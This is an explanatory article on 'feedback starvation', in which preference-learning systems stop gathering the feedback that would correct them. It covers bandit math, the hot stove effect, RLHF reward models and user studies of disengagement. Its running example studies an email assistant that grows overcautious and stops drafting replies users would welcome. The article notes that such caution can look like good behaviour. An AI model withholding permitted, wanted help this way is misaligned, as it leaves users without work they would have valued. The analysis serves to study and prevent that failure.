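# Feedback Starvation: How Systems That Learn Human Preferences Lose the Signals They Learn From, and How to Prevent It

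## What feedback starvation is, and the ideas needed to follow it

Feedback starvation is a loop in which a system that learns from people makes mistakes, and the mistakes reduce the feedback that would have corrected them. Consider an assistant that handles a person's office email. When a message arrives, the assistant can draft a reply unasked, or it can take the safe course and wait for an instruction. In its first week, it drafts two replies that annoy the user. One has the wrong tone, and the other answers a message the user meant to ignore. The assistant lowers its estimate of how welcome its drafts are and stops drafting. The user would have been glad of most of the drafts it could have written over the following months, but the assistant never learns this because it would have to write more drafts to see how the user reacts to them.

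The story is invented, but assistants of this kind are on the market. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes a feature that does research overnight without a specific request, presents the results in the morning, and adjusts to the user's thumbs up or thumbs down. The agents that OpenAI announced in September 2026 can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Designers of such products have to decide when the software should act on its own. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) explains that research on "mixed-initiative" systems, in which either the person or the software may take the next step, treats this as a decision made without knowing for certain what the user wants or how much harm a badly timed interruption would do.

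### The loop, link by link

The loop starts with a mistake, even a small one. Two drafts can go badly even if most would go well. The system can also learn the wrong lesson from a fair complaint. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) describes game players who had an AI helper called PEARL. Those who disliked its unrequested advice rarely objected to the content, and several valued its explanations when they had sought them out. A system that records only "the user disliked this" cannot distinguish bad help from good help at a bad time.

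The mistake then cuts off feedback, because the assistant has stopped drafting and the user has no drafts to accept, edit or reject. The estimate stays poor, since a year later it still rests on the same two observations from the first week. This poor estimate makes the assistant's behaviour worse or more timid. The assistant waits, and if its designers let it generalise from email to other tasks, it may also stop proposing meeting times or flagging deadlines. Each action it drops removes another source of feedback, so the loop repeats.

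*Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) comes closest to stating this loop in one place. It points out that an assistant's abilities and limits shape how people use it, and that this use shapes the data from which developers judge those abilities and limits. This can happen without any component malfunctioning, because it is sensible for users to avoid what went badly and for developers to estimate from the data they have.

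### How the data dry up

In the office story, the system stops getting feedback about one action because it stops trying that action. The user may still be rating other things every day, so the total volume of feedback need not fall, and a dashboard that counts ratings per week would show nothing wrong.

An assistant also loses feedback when the user stops rating its work. It may keep drafting for a user who, tired of correcting it, closes each draft without comment, which removes most of what it could learn from. Silence is hard to interpret. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a work on proactive assistants, notes that a person may ignore a suggestion because they have their hands full, are in company, are on the move, or have no interest in it. A designer who counts silence as rejection or approval makes an assumption that the data do not support. The ratings that do arrive can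 also mislead if people are more willing to report bad experiences than good ones, a tendency known as selective response.

When people leave a system that serves them poorly, it loses every kind of feedback from them, including the reactions that would have contradicted it. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) calls this a "sampling feedback loop" when the system's own decisions change who remains in its data, and gives the example of non-native speakers who give up on products that serve them less well. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) adds that recommendations affect which users stay, and that those users, who make up the population the system observes, influence who joins.

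Disengagement means that a person leaves a system, ignores it or stops rating it, temporarily or for good. It calls for different repairs than when the system itself has stopped trying something. An operator can switch drafting back on, but getting a user to rate again takes the user's cooperation. The system also can't experiment with a user who has left, so the risk of departure affects how much it should experiment.

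### Stuck, or overcautious

A starved system can get stuck on a poor choice. Suppose the assistant sends a long summary of the inbox every morning, and the user finds it tolerable but would much prefer a short list of urgent messages. The assistant keeps getting accurate feedback on the summary, but that feedback contains no information about the list, which the assistant tried once on a bad day or never tried.

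The system may instead become overcautious, avoiding or refusing actions that people would have approved. Doing nothing in these cases is also a poor choice, but it needs separate treatment because it gives people so little to react to. A user who gets a poor summary every morning may eventually complain, but few users complain about a draft that the system never wrote. Excess caution can even look like good behaviour, because the error count is low and the complaints have stopped.

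A quiet assistant may be right to wait, though, either because the user dislikes unrequested drafts or because one bad draft does more harm than several good ones do good. Its logs can look identical to those of an assistant that is wrong to wait, and much of the subject's difficulty comes from this.

### Learning what people want

Preference learning means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings, corrections or behaviour. Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for a good result, such as a good email reply. A person may score an answer from 1 to 5, give it a thumbs up or down, or pick the better of two answers shown side by side. Side-by-side comparison is the most common of these for training language models. Recognising the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one.

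Human comparisons are expensive. In *Preference Data*, Lambert estimates that a small contract with an annotation company costs roughly $500,000, and notes that the data are sparse relative to the complexity of what they have to represent. Developers therefore train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a given output, and use it instead of asking a person about every output.

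The usual reward model rests on a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength *p*, and that a judge comparing items *i* and *j* prefers *i* with probability

P(*i* preferred to *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

If one draft has strength 3 and another has strength 1, the judge picks the stronger draft three times in four. It is convenient to replace each strength by a score *r* that can take any value, with *p* = e^*r*. The formula then becomes

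P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 point gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. A high score therefore means that an answer is better than the alternatives, but it does not establish that the answer is good.

Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made. For each pair, it computes a penalty equal to −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). The penalty is about 0.13 when the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores the chosen answer 2 points below. Minimising the average penalty over all pairs produces the reward model. A kind of answer that appears in no pair adds no penalty, so the comparisons don't directly correct its score. The model extrapolates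 that score from the answers people did see.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to train a language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's requests. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. People don't rate answers during this last step, so any error in the reward model directly affects what the language model learns. Developers also prefer to collect comparisons on answers from the current model or a close relative of it. If training has already made some kind of answer rare, raters will seldom see it in the next round,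 which is the same problem the office assistant had.

### Choosing while still learning

Simplified, the assistant's decision is a bandit problem, in which a chooser repeatedly picks among options of unknown value and sees only the result of the option it picked. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with different, unlisted odds and can learn about a machine only by playing it. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) works through the simplest version, in which every try ends in success or failure and each option has a fixed but unknown probability of success.

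The learner needs a starting belief about each option's success rate, called a prior. For success-or-failure problems, the standard choice is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. The learner acts as if it had already seen α successes and β failures. The expected success rate is α / (α + β), and a larger α + β means a firmer belief. When the learner tries an option, it adds 1 to that option's α after a success or 1 to its β after a failure. The other options' counts don't change.

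Two priors can have the same mean of 0.8 but different strengths, such as one made of 8 imaginary successes and 2 failures and another made of 80 and 20. Two real failures lower the mean to 8/12, or about 0.67, with the weaker prior, but only to 80/102, or about 0.78, with the stronger one. Stating a prior therefore means stating a strength as well as a best guess. A declared prior is one that its designers write down in advance so that other people can read, question and change it. When α = β = 1, the prior is flat, meaning that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.

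A greedy learner always picks the option with the best current estimate. Russo and colleagues show how this can fail with three options whose true success rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The learner starts with a flat prior for each option, so it estimates every rate at 0.5. If it happens to try the 0.7 option first and succeeds twice, its estimate for that option rises to 0.75 while the others stay at 0.5, so it picks the same option again. With further tries, the estimate settles near the true rate of 0.7. Because this is still above 0.5, the learner keeps picking that option and doesn't correct its estimates for the two better ones.

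*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) uses the term "decoy" for what keeps such a learner stuck. A decoy is a false account of the rewards that makes the learner's current choice look best and correctly predicts that choice's reward. In the office example, the decoy is the theory that drafts are unwelcome and waiting is fine. If this theory correctly predicts how the user reacts to waiting, no amount of waiting will refute it.

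Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with always choosing the best option. A learner that settles on the 0.7 option when a 0.9 option exists loses 0.2 of a success per round on average, or about 200 successes over a thousand rounds. A learner that finds the best option and stays with it also builds up some regret while it searches, but its regret then stops growing.

Escaping from a decoy takes exploration, which means trying an option partly to learn about it rather than because it looks best now. The crudest method is to choose at random a small fraction of the time. Russo and colleagues give an example of why this is wasteful. A learner has tried options A and B a thousand times each, with 600 successes for A and 400 for B. It has tried option C five times, with 2 successes. B and C have both succeeded 40% of the time, but B is almost certainly worse than A, while C could easily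 be better. Random exploration still tries B as often as C.

Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, avoids this by choosing each option with the probability that it is best under current beliefs. The learner draws one random value from each option's Beta distribution, picks the option with the highest draw, observes the result and updates that option's counts. In the example, it would pick A about 82% of the time, C about 18%, and B almost never. As the counts for C grow, its draws vary less, and the learner either comes to favor C or rarely picks it.

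The textbook bandit problem assumes that every try returns a result and that the slot machine is still there for the next try. These assumptions fail when people stop rating or leave.

### A subject in several literatures

"Feedback starvation" is not an established technical term, and the account of it draws on fields that have largely used their own vocabularies. Bandit theory explains mathematically when a learner gets stuck and how much reward it gives up by exploring. Psychology and the study of organisations contribute the hot stove effect, a bias that arises because learners who avoid what looks bad correct their overestimates but not their underestimates (Denrell, 2024, *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*). Research on recommender systems, which choose what videos, products or articles to show people, has long dealt with software that learns from responses to its own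 output. Such software can "get stuck in its own assumptions", as the primer *Recommender Systems* (2023) puts it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a trap in which the loop censors the data the system needs for learning. Work on fairness in automated decisions examines how a system's treatment of people affects who stays in its data. Research on human-computer interaction examines when people welcome unrequested help and when it drives them away. The literature on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) covers how to collect human preferences at scale and what happens to a model that learns from too few of them.

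## Why an early underestimate goes uncorrected

An early underestimate can survive even when the learner weighs its evidence correctly and the user stays and reacts honestly to every draft, because the results so far determine how much more evidence the learner collects. An assistant that gives up on drafting after two bad replies looks like a poor reasoner, but more careful reasoning helps less than a designer might expect.

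### The hot stove effect

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) approached this problem through the study of organisations. They argued that anyone who repeats what worked and drops what didn't will become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and novel ones. They used this to explain why people and firms often seem averse to risk and resistant to change, which observers usually attribute to character or culture.

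Denrell later modeled the effect with two periods, which makes the bias easy to calculate. An option's payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The learner tries the option *k* times and computes the average payoff, x̄₁. If x̄₁ is above a cutoff *c*, the learner tries the option *h* more times; otherwise, it tries the option only *l* more times, where *l* is smaller than *h*. It then averages all the payoffs from both periods to get x̄₂. Since the true mean is 0, an unbiased procedure would give 0 on average.

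Let *m* be the number of later tries, either *h* or *l*. The later payoffs sum to 0 on average whatever *m* is, so for a given x̄₁ the expected final average is *k*x̄₁ / (*k* + *m*). The first average therefore has a weight of *k* / (*k* + *h*) if it is high and a larger weight, *k* / (*k* + *l*), if it is low.

It remains to work out how much high and low starts contribute. The first average is itself normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ/√*k*. Values above *c* contribute (σ/√*k*) · φ(*c*√*k*/σ) to its mean, where φ(*z*) = e^(−*z*²/2) / √(2π) is the standard normal density. Values below *c* contribute the same amount with a minus sign, because the two contributions must sum to 0. Multiplying each contribution by its weight and adding them gives

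E[x̄₂] = −σ√*k* (*h* − *l*) / ((*k* + *l*)(*k* + *h*)) · φ(*c*√*k*/σ).

Suppose the learner starts with 2 tries, then takes 10 more if their average is positive and 1 more if it is not, with σ = 1 and *c* = 0. The fraction is √2 × 9 / (3 × 12), or about 0.354, and φ(0) is about 0.399, so the bias is −0.141. The bias is negative because ten more tries dilute a lucky start much more than one more try dilutes an unlucky one. A learner whose first two payoffs average +1 ends, on average, with an estimate of 2/12, or about 0.17, while one whose first two average −1 ends, on average, at −2/3.

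Denrell reports that 58.7% of learners finish with a negative average, and an exact calculation gives 58.5%. Out of 100 learners, 50 start above zero and 50 below. About 18 of the first group fall below zero during their ten further tries, while only about 10 of the second group rise above it with their single further try.

The bias grows in proportion to the payoffs' standard deviation, σ, so a σ of 5 gives a bias of −0.705. This is one reason the effect disfavors risky options. The bias vanishes if the learner takes the same number of further tries regardless of the first results, and it turns positive if the learner tries more after a bad start. Denrell proves that the negative bias holds for any payoff distribution, as long as a better first average always leads to more tries afterward. It also holds for learners that give recent results extra weight, so a designer can't remove it by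 switching from plain averages to a running estimate of this kind.

Denrell cites experiments that support the effect in individuals, and studies that use it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are and how executives' past experience shapes the risks they take. These studies are about people, but the same arithmetic applies to any learner. Learning more slowly is a partial remedy. Denrell and March found that learners who adapt slowly or imprecisely, or who remember less reliably, are more willing to take up risky and new activities, but they also persist longer with options that really are poor.

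### Why careful updating doesn't remove it

A plain average treats 3 observations and 12 observations alike, although a learner with only 3 should be less confident in its estimate. A Bayesian learner accounts for this automatically, because its prior has more influence when there are fewer observations.

Denrell considers learners whose options have different true means, distributed exactly as the learners' prior assumes. After the first period, the belief a learner should expect to hold after the second equals its current belief, because if it could expect to become more optimistic, it should already have raised its estimate. This holds whatever rule decides the number of further tries. Averaged over all learners, the final belief therefore equals the mean of the prior, which is also the average of the true means.

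Most of these learners nevertheless finish below that mean. In Denrell's example the true means follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the payoffs vary around each true mean with a standard deviation of 1. The learners follow the same rule as before, with 2 tries and then 10 or 1. Half of the true means are negative, but 53.4% of the learners end up with a negative belief. With a payoff standard deviation of 5, the share is 57.7%. (The paper labels that 5 a variance, but the result fits a standard deviation.)

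The two facts are compatible because the beliefs are lopsided. If six learners believe −2 and four believe +3, the average is 0 and most are below it. Learners whose early evidence is unfavorable collect little more, so their beliefs stay fairly close to the prior, while the others collect more and their beliefs can move further out. An operator could therefore find that the average belief of a thousand assistants exactly matches the average truth, even though the typical assistant is too pessimistic.

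In these models, the learner tries the option at least once more even after a poor result, and the bias fades with more tries. The office assistant stops drafting altogether, so its bias remains.

### The office assistant in numbers

Suppose the user welcomes 70% of the assistant's drafts, and waiting for an instruction is always worth half as much as a welcome draft. The assistant knows the value of waiting but not how often the user welcomes its drafts. The user reacts clearly to every draft, good or bad, and never leaves, so selective response and disengagement play no part.

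The assistant starts from the flat prior, Beta(1,1), and drafts as long as its estimate is at least 0.5. After *s* welcome drafts and *f* unwelcome ones, its estimate is (1 + *s*) / (2 + *s* + *f*), which is at least 0.5 exactly when *s* is at least *f*. It therefore drafts at first and stops the first time unwelcome drafts outnumber welcome ones. It never starts again, because it learns nothing about drafts while it waits.

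How likely this is follows from an old piece of probability theory called the gambler's ruin, which gives the chance that a gambler with favourable odds still goes broke. Call *s* − *f* the assistant's lead. Each draft raises the lead by 1 with probability 0.7 and lowers it by 1 with probability 0.3. Let *r* be the probability that the lead ever falls one step below its present level. The next draft may go badly, which does it at once. Or the next draft may go well, and then the lead has to fall two steps, each with probability *r*. So

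*r* = 0.3 + 0.7*r*².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 0.3/0.7. The lead tends to grow, so the fall is not certain, which rules out 1. The assistant therefore stops for good with probability 3/7, or about 43%, even though drafting is the better policy for this user. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) similarly treats a greedy learner's abandonment of one of several options as a random walk crossing a boundary.

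The assistant is most likely to stop early. It has a 30% chance of stopping after its first draft, 6.3% after its third, and 2.6% after its fifth. It can't stop after an even number of drafts. About 85% of the assistants that ever stop do so within three drafts. Once an assistant's welcome drafts outnumber its unwelcome ones by five, it has only a 0.6% chance of ever stopping.

An assistant that stops after a single bad draft estimates the welcome rate at one third. Its beliefs, now Beta(1,2), still give a 25% probability that the true rate is above 0.5, but a greedy rule doesn't use that probability.

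Once the assistant stops, it loses 0.2 of a welcome draft per message. The same argument gives a stopping probability of (1 − *p*) / *p* for any welcome rate *p* above one half. The last column below is that probability times the loss per message, ignoring the few messages before the assistant stops.

| Drafts the user welcomes | Chance of stopping for good | Loss per message once stopped | Average loss per 1,000 messages |
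|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 0.1 | 67 |
| 70% | 43% | 0.2 | 86 |
| 80% | 25% | 0.3 | 75 |
| 90% | 11% | 0.4 | 44 |

The average loss peaks when the user welcomes about 71% of drafts, because drafting is then clearly worthwhile but a bad first draft is still common. The average loss is lower at 60%, where the assistant usually stops drafting but little value is lost when it does, and at 90%, where stopping would lose a lot of value but rarely happens.

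The calculation also connects with the Bayesian result if we suppose that the assistants serve many users whose welcome rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as the flat prior assumes. Half of the assistants have users who welcome fewer than half their drafts, and all of these assistants eventually stop, correctly. About another 19% stop by mistake, which brings the total to about 69%. The assistants' estimates still average 0.5, but 69% of them are below 0.5.

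An assistant that has stopped offering drafts is therefore probably right, although about 28% of those that stop are wrong. With a more favourable or firmer prior, an assistant would keep offering drafts after more bad ones, but it would also send more drafts to users who don't want them.

### How general the trap is

A learner can get stuck this way even with more than one unknown option and less convenient numbers than in the office example. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes the standard example, in which a greedy learner tries each option once and then always picks the one with the highest average so far. If the best option fails on its first try and another succeeds, the best option's average is 0. The other option's average can fall but never reaches 0, so the learner never returns to the best one. With success rates of 0.7 and 0.5, this happens 15%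 of the time.

A longer trial period makes such bad luck rarer but doesn't rule it out. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that if a learner explores for any fixed number of rounds and is greedy afterwards, its regret grows in proportion to time on some problems. The best option may fail in every trial while a worse one succeeds. The probability of this may be small, but it doesn't shrink however long the learner then runs.

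This kind of argument gives a probability of failure that falls exponentially with the number of initial samples. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) improves on it by essentially removing that exponential dependence, so a moderate amount of initial data protects less than the simple example suggests. Its setting is a review site where each customer reads all earlier reviews and buys whichever of two products looks better. Together the customers behave like a greedy algorithm, even though no designer chose one. Pessimistic customers fail about as often as neutral ones, and so do Bayesian customers whose beliefs about the two products are independent Beta distributions.

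In all these cases the options are unrelated, so a result for one gives no information about another. Real systems often have information about how their options are related. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, by Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, identifies which kinds of such information are enough for a greedy learner to succeed.

In this analysis, a problem consists of a true reward function, which gives the average reward of each option, and a list of the reward functions the learner considers possible. A decoy is a function on that list, other than the true one, that ranks an inferior option first and gives that option its correct average reward.

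A problem without decoys is called self-identifiable, which means that learning the exact average reward of any inferior option is enough to show that it is inferior. Suppose the office assistant knew that the values of drafting and waiting add up to 1.2. By waiting, it would learn that waiting is worth 0.5, and it could then infer that drafting is worth 0.7. If it didn't know the sum, drafting could be worth anything from 0 to 1 as far as it could tell, and every value below 0.5 supplies a decoy.

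The theorem covers problems with finitely many options and candidate functions, where rewards vary normally around their averages with a variance of 1. The learner fits a function from the list to its data by least squares and picks that function's best option. Write *K* for the number of options and *T*₀ for the number of warm-up rounds that supply the first data. For a given function, write Γ for the smallest non-zero difference between its value for any option and the value another candidate gives that option. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo prove two statements:

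- If the problem is self-identifiable, the greedy learner's expected regret after *t* rounds is at most *T*₀ + (*K*/Γ)² · O(log *t*), whatever the warm-up data. Here Γ belongs to the true function.
- If a decoy exists and the warm-up data contain one sample of each option, then with some probability above zero the learner picks the decoy's option in every later round. Its expected regret is then at least that probability, times the reward it loses per round, times the number of rounds after the warm-up.

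To prove that the learner succeeds, suppose it has chosen an inferior option on the order of *K*/Γ² times, up to logarithmic factors. With high probability, the option's observed average is now within Γ/2 of its true value, and no other value on the list is that close to the average. A function with the wrong value for this option therefore fits the data worse than the true function does, so the learner selects a function with the right value. By self-identifiability, that function rates some other option higher, and the learner stops choosing the inferior one. The learner therefore chooses each inferior option only a limited number of times.

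The proof that the learner can fail combines two unlucky events. In the warm-up, the single sample of every option other than the decoy's own lands within Γ/2 of the value the decoy predicts for it, where Γ is now defined for the decoy. In every later round, the running average of the decoy's option stays within Γ/2 of its true value. If both happen, the decoy always fits best and the learner always picks its option. The two events are independent because they involve different options, and each has a positive probability, so there is a positive probability that both happen and the learner never switches to another option.

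The chance that a greedy learner gets stuck for good may be tiny. The proof guarantees only that it is at least e^(−O(*K*/Γ²)). With two options and a Γ of 0.2, *K*/Γ² is 50, and if the unspecified constant in the exponent were 1, this lower bound would be about 2 in 10²². The actual chance can be much higher, as in the simple case of the office assistant, where it was 43%. Finding how often a particular system gets stuck requires a calculation or simulation of that system.

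But Slivkins, Xu and Zuo found decoys in almost all instances of several standard families of problems, including those where rewards are linear in an option's features and those where similar options have similar rewards.

### Traps that a rational learner accepts

Economists encountered the same problem in the 1970s when studying a seller who doesn't know how demand responds to price. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, recount a result from Rothschild (1974), *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*. Rothschild showed that a seller choosing from a finite set of prices is not, in general, guaranteed to learn the true response eventually, even by following the best possible policy. Economists call this incomplete learning.

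In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. At a price of 1, both curves predict a sale half the time, so sales at that price provide no evidence about which curve is right. The seller always charges the price that currently looks most profitable, and that price is exactly 1 when the seller assigns the flatter curve a probability of two thirds. A seller who starts at fifty-fifty can approach this belief but never pass it. The belief is certain to converge to two thirds if the flatter curve is correct, and does so half the time if the steeper one is. The seller is then left with a doubt that its own prices never resolve, whereas a learner with a decoy holds a firm false belief.

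A learner that values information can also get stuck. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2012) shows that incomplete learning can be optimal for a learner that cares about the future but discounts it heavily. The office assistant example shows why the length of the future matters. After one bad draft, another draft has an expected loss of 0.17, the difference between 0.5 and one third. Knowing the user's true welcome rate would be worth about 0.04 per message on average. With three messages left, even perfect knowledge would be worth less than the expected loss from one more draft. With a thousand left, it would be worth about 42, so giving up after one draft is hard to defend.

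### When greedy learning works

Designers have reasons to want a greedy system. Exploration tends to give current users worse results, mainly for the benefit of later ones, and it complicates the software. Where users make the choices themselves, a platform can't force them to experiment. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo also note that large-scale experiments have given mixed results, with greedy learning doing well in some settings, and their theory helps explain which ones.

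The most useful case is one where situations vary and a simple rule connects them. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees information called a context before each choice. For an email assistant, the context might be a message's length, urgency and sender. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of such features, with the same unknown weights throughout. If the contexts vary enough, the rewards from any policy the learner might settle on form a set of linear equations whose only solution is the true weights. The learner can then use these weights to calculate the value of choices it isn't making. This rules out decoys without deliberate exploration, because the incoming messages already provide enough variety.

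Suppose the assistant stops drafting replies to clients after a bad start but keeps drafting replies to colleagues. If length and urgency affect both groups in the same way, colleagues' reactions keep correcting the weights on those features, and the estimate for clients can recover. But if clients react to something the assistant can't learn from colleagues' messages, the estimate can stay wrong indefinitely. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo construct decoys of this kind, in which the best option depends on a feature that no other option involves.

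The simple rule matters as much as the variety. If the learner assumes only that similar situations have similar rewards, each result is informative only about similar cases, so decoys exist in almost all instances even with contexts. A designer who relies on variety alone should therefore check how far the system's model generalises from the cases it still tries to those it has dropped.

Greedy learning can also do well when there are very many options and many of them are nearly as good as the best, because a learner that wrongly abandons one good option soon finds another. An assistant choosing between drafting and waiting has only two options, so it can't recover this way.

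Finally, a greedy learner may be good enough if it won't run for long. Zhou and colleagues split its regret into the reward lost by trying poor options before dropping them and the reward lost by settling on the wrong one. Only the second loss keeps growing with time. They add imaginary successes and tries to each option's record, which makes the learner slower to abandon it. As this adjustment gets stronger, the probability of settling on the wrong option falls exponentially, but the loss from trying poor options rises. In their simulations, greedy learners with well-chosen adjustments matched or beat Thompson sampling over a range of finite horizons. These learners could still settle permanently on the wrong option, but the expected loss from that was smaller than the loss from continued exploration would have been.

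## Do early mistakes make people stop giving feedback?

The office assistant in the last section had an ideal user, who reacted clearly to every draft and never left. Real users who get a bad draft may complain or correct it, which adds feedback. Or they may stop giving feedback, either by going silent while still using the assistant or by leaving.

Researchers have often seen people stop giving feedback, but mostly after a system had begun to work well enough or its novelty had worn off. There is less evidence that mistakes are the cause. The largest source is data from an airline's marketing emails, where the effect is small. Owners of a learning thermostat mostly corrected its early mistakes and stopped paying attention later. Chatbot users settle into habits quickly, but the studies showing this don't test whether errors are the reason. There is even less evidence that early mistakes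 make people leave for good.

### An irrelevant email and the next click

Bastani, Harsha and colleagues, in *Learning Personalized Product Recommendations with Customer Disengagement*, studied an airline that sent seven email campaigns in a year to members of its loyalty programme. Marketing staff chose the discounted destinations by hand, and every customer got the same ones. Each email therefore suited some of the 130,510 customers in the sample better than others, and the researchers used that difference in their analysis.

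They first took the clicks from the first five campaigns and estimated how relevant each later email would be to each customer. For this they used collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's tastes from the records of people with similar ones. They then tested whether the relevance of the sixth email predicted clicks on the seventh, after allowing for the relevance of the seventh itself. If customers judge each email on its merits, the sixth should make no difference. The fitted model was

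P(click on the seventh email) = *f*(−3.62 + 0.06 × relevance of the sixth + 0.02 × relevance of the seventh),

where *f* is the same curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability in the Bradley-Terry model. The coefficient of 0.06 is about six times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

However, the effect is small. With both relevance scores at zero, the predicted click rate is 2.6%. One more point of relevance in the sixth email adds about 16 clicks per 10,000 customers, and one more point in the seventh adds about 5. At 0.06 log-odds per point, doubling the odds of a click would take a relevance gap of nearly 12 points, yet the paper's introduction describes customers as "far more likely" to click if the previous recommendation was relevant.

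It is also odd that the previous email seems to matter more than the one the customer has just received. Disengagement would explain this, because customers who had stopped reading would not notice how good the seventh email was. But everyone got the same emails, so relevance varied only because customers' tastes did, and those whose tastes matched the sixth email may click more in general. Bastani and colleagues argue that their estimates are unbiased because the airline fixed the campaigns in advance and didn't target them, but they caution that the data are observational and the results suggestive.

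The data show silence that lasts for at least one email. A missing click may mean that the customer disliked the offer or never looked at it, and the records end with the seventh campaign, so they don't show whether anyone left for good. Bastani and colleagues nevertheless use the result to motivate a model that assumes poor recommendations can make customers leave permanently. From that model they derive the Constrained Bandit, a more cautious way to explore.

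Psychologists have run randomised experiments on a related question, whether people stop relying on a model after seeing it make mistakes. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants who had seen a statistical model's forecasts, including its errors, were less willing to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had also seen it beat the human. They called this "algorithm aversion". The same researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. These experiments measured whom people relied on and did not require anyone to rate or correct anything, so they are evidence about whether people stop using a system, not whether they stop giving it feedback. The second finding is still useful to designers, because a system can learn from the same adjustments that keep people using it.

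### When mistakes bring more feedback

The Nest thermostat, which went on sale in 2011, builds a heating and cooling schedule from its owners' temperature changes, so every adjustment is feedback. A motion sensor also switches the device to an energy-saving "Away" setting when it detects nobody at home. In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had bought a Nest. Ten of the households also kept a diary for up to three weeks.

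The thermostat made many mistakes. When one man turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting, the device treated this as a lasting preference. Most owners didn't stop giving feedback right away because of such mistakes. They usually did more, checking the schedule for strange entries, deleting those they didn't want and entering their own. Even owners who were annoyed by the changes tended to leave the learning function on.

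Some owners did cut off feedback, though, and two cases come close to the loop in the office story. One man decided that the thermostat merely memorised whatever he did. He erased the schedule after about a week and then changed the temperature no more than three times a day, so that it would have less to memorise. Another man turned off automatic switching after the thermostat set itself to Away while he was working at home and the room grew warm. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house, and he regretted his decision. He still left the feature off because he suspected it would fail again, so he couldn't find out whether it would work.

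Only one of the 19 households had abandoned the device. But these owners had paid $249 for a thermostat when an ordinary programmable one cost $30 to $40, and most were technically skilled men with a strong interest in gadgets. They had more reason to persist than someone trying a free assistant.

*How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a learner could even win back a trainer's attention by making mistakes. In a laboratory experiment, students trained a program to play Tetris by pressing one key to reward a move and another to punish it. For one group, the program always made the move it predicted the trainer would like best. For a second group, it made worse moves whenever the trainer's feedback became less frequent. For a third, it also made worse moves, but timed them using the feedback record of someone in the second group. Including the third group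 separates the effect of mistakes made in response to a trainer's less frequent feedback from the effect of mistakes in general.

Across all the trainers in the analysis, the frequency of feedback did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers then looked only at people who had trained a competent player, since a deliberate bad move stands out only if most moves are good. In this group, the ten trainers whose programs made deliberately bad moves in response to silence gave somewhat more feedback than the 16 whose programs always made their best move, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The paper's introduction reports the increase without this qualification, which overstates the evidence.

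In the full sample, the programs that made deliberate mistakes also ended up playing significantly worse. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be because reactions to bad moves teach a program little about choosing among good ones, or because frustrated trainers gave poorer feedback.

Before the analysis, the researchers removed 15 people who had hardly responded or had trained too briefly. Nine of them had programs whose mistakes followed someone else's record, four had programs that reacted to their own silence, and two had programs that always made their best move. These numbers are too small to draw conclusions from, and the last group was also smaller. But the comparison of feedback rates leaves out people who stop responding, and they are the ones who matter for feedback starvation.

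Failures don't always drive people away over longer periods either. In *Interacting with Alexa*, Senette (2026) followed one adult with Down syndrome who used Amazon's voice assistant at home for nine months. Most requests were for music or device control, and these succeeded only moderately often, partly because the assistant handled the participant's speech poorly. Use still held steady at roughly 600 to 850 interactions a month, except for one month when the device was switched off. The participant repeated requests less often over time. Senette connects this with more effective phrasing, but giving up sooner on failed requests would also reduce the number of retries. A single case can't establish how common such persistence is.

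### When people go quiet because the system works

In *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014) went back to nine of the original thermostat households 12 to 21 months after installation and interviewed 15 people. Many couldn't remember when they had last looked at the schedule, and only two said they still paid attention to the device to save energy. Most touched it only to change the temperature directly.

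The main reasons were that the novelty had worn off, people forgot, and many assumed the thermostat was working properly. Annoyance mattered less. One owner said he trusted it because it was computerised and lit up when he put his hand near it. When the researchers asked owners to look at their records, people in four of the nine households found that the device was not doing what they had thought. One couple believed it was adjusting to their habits, but one of their two thermostats had no schedule, even though its learning function was on.

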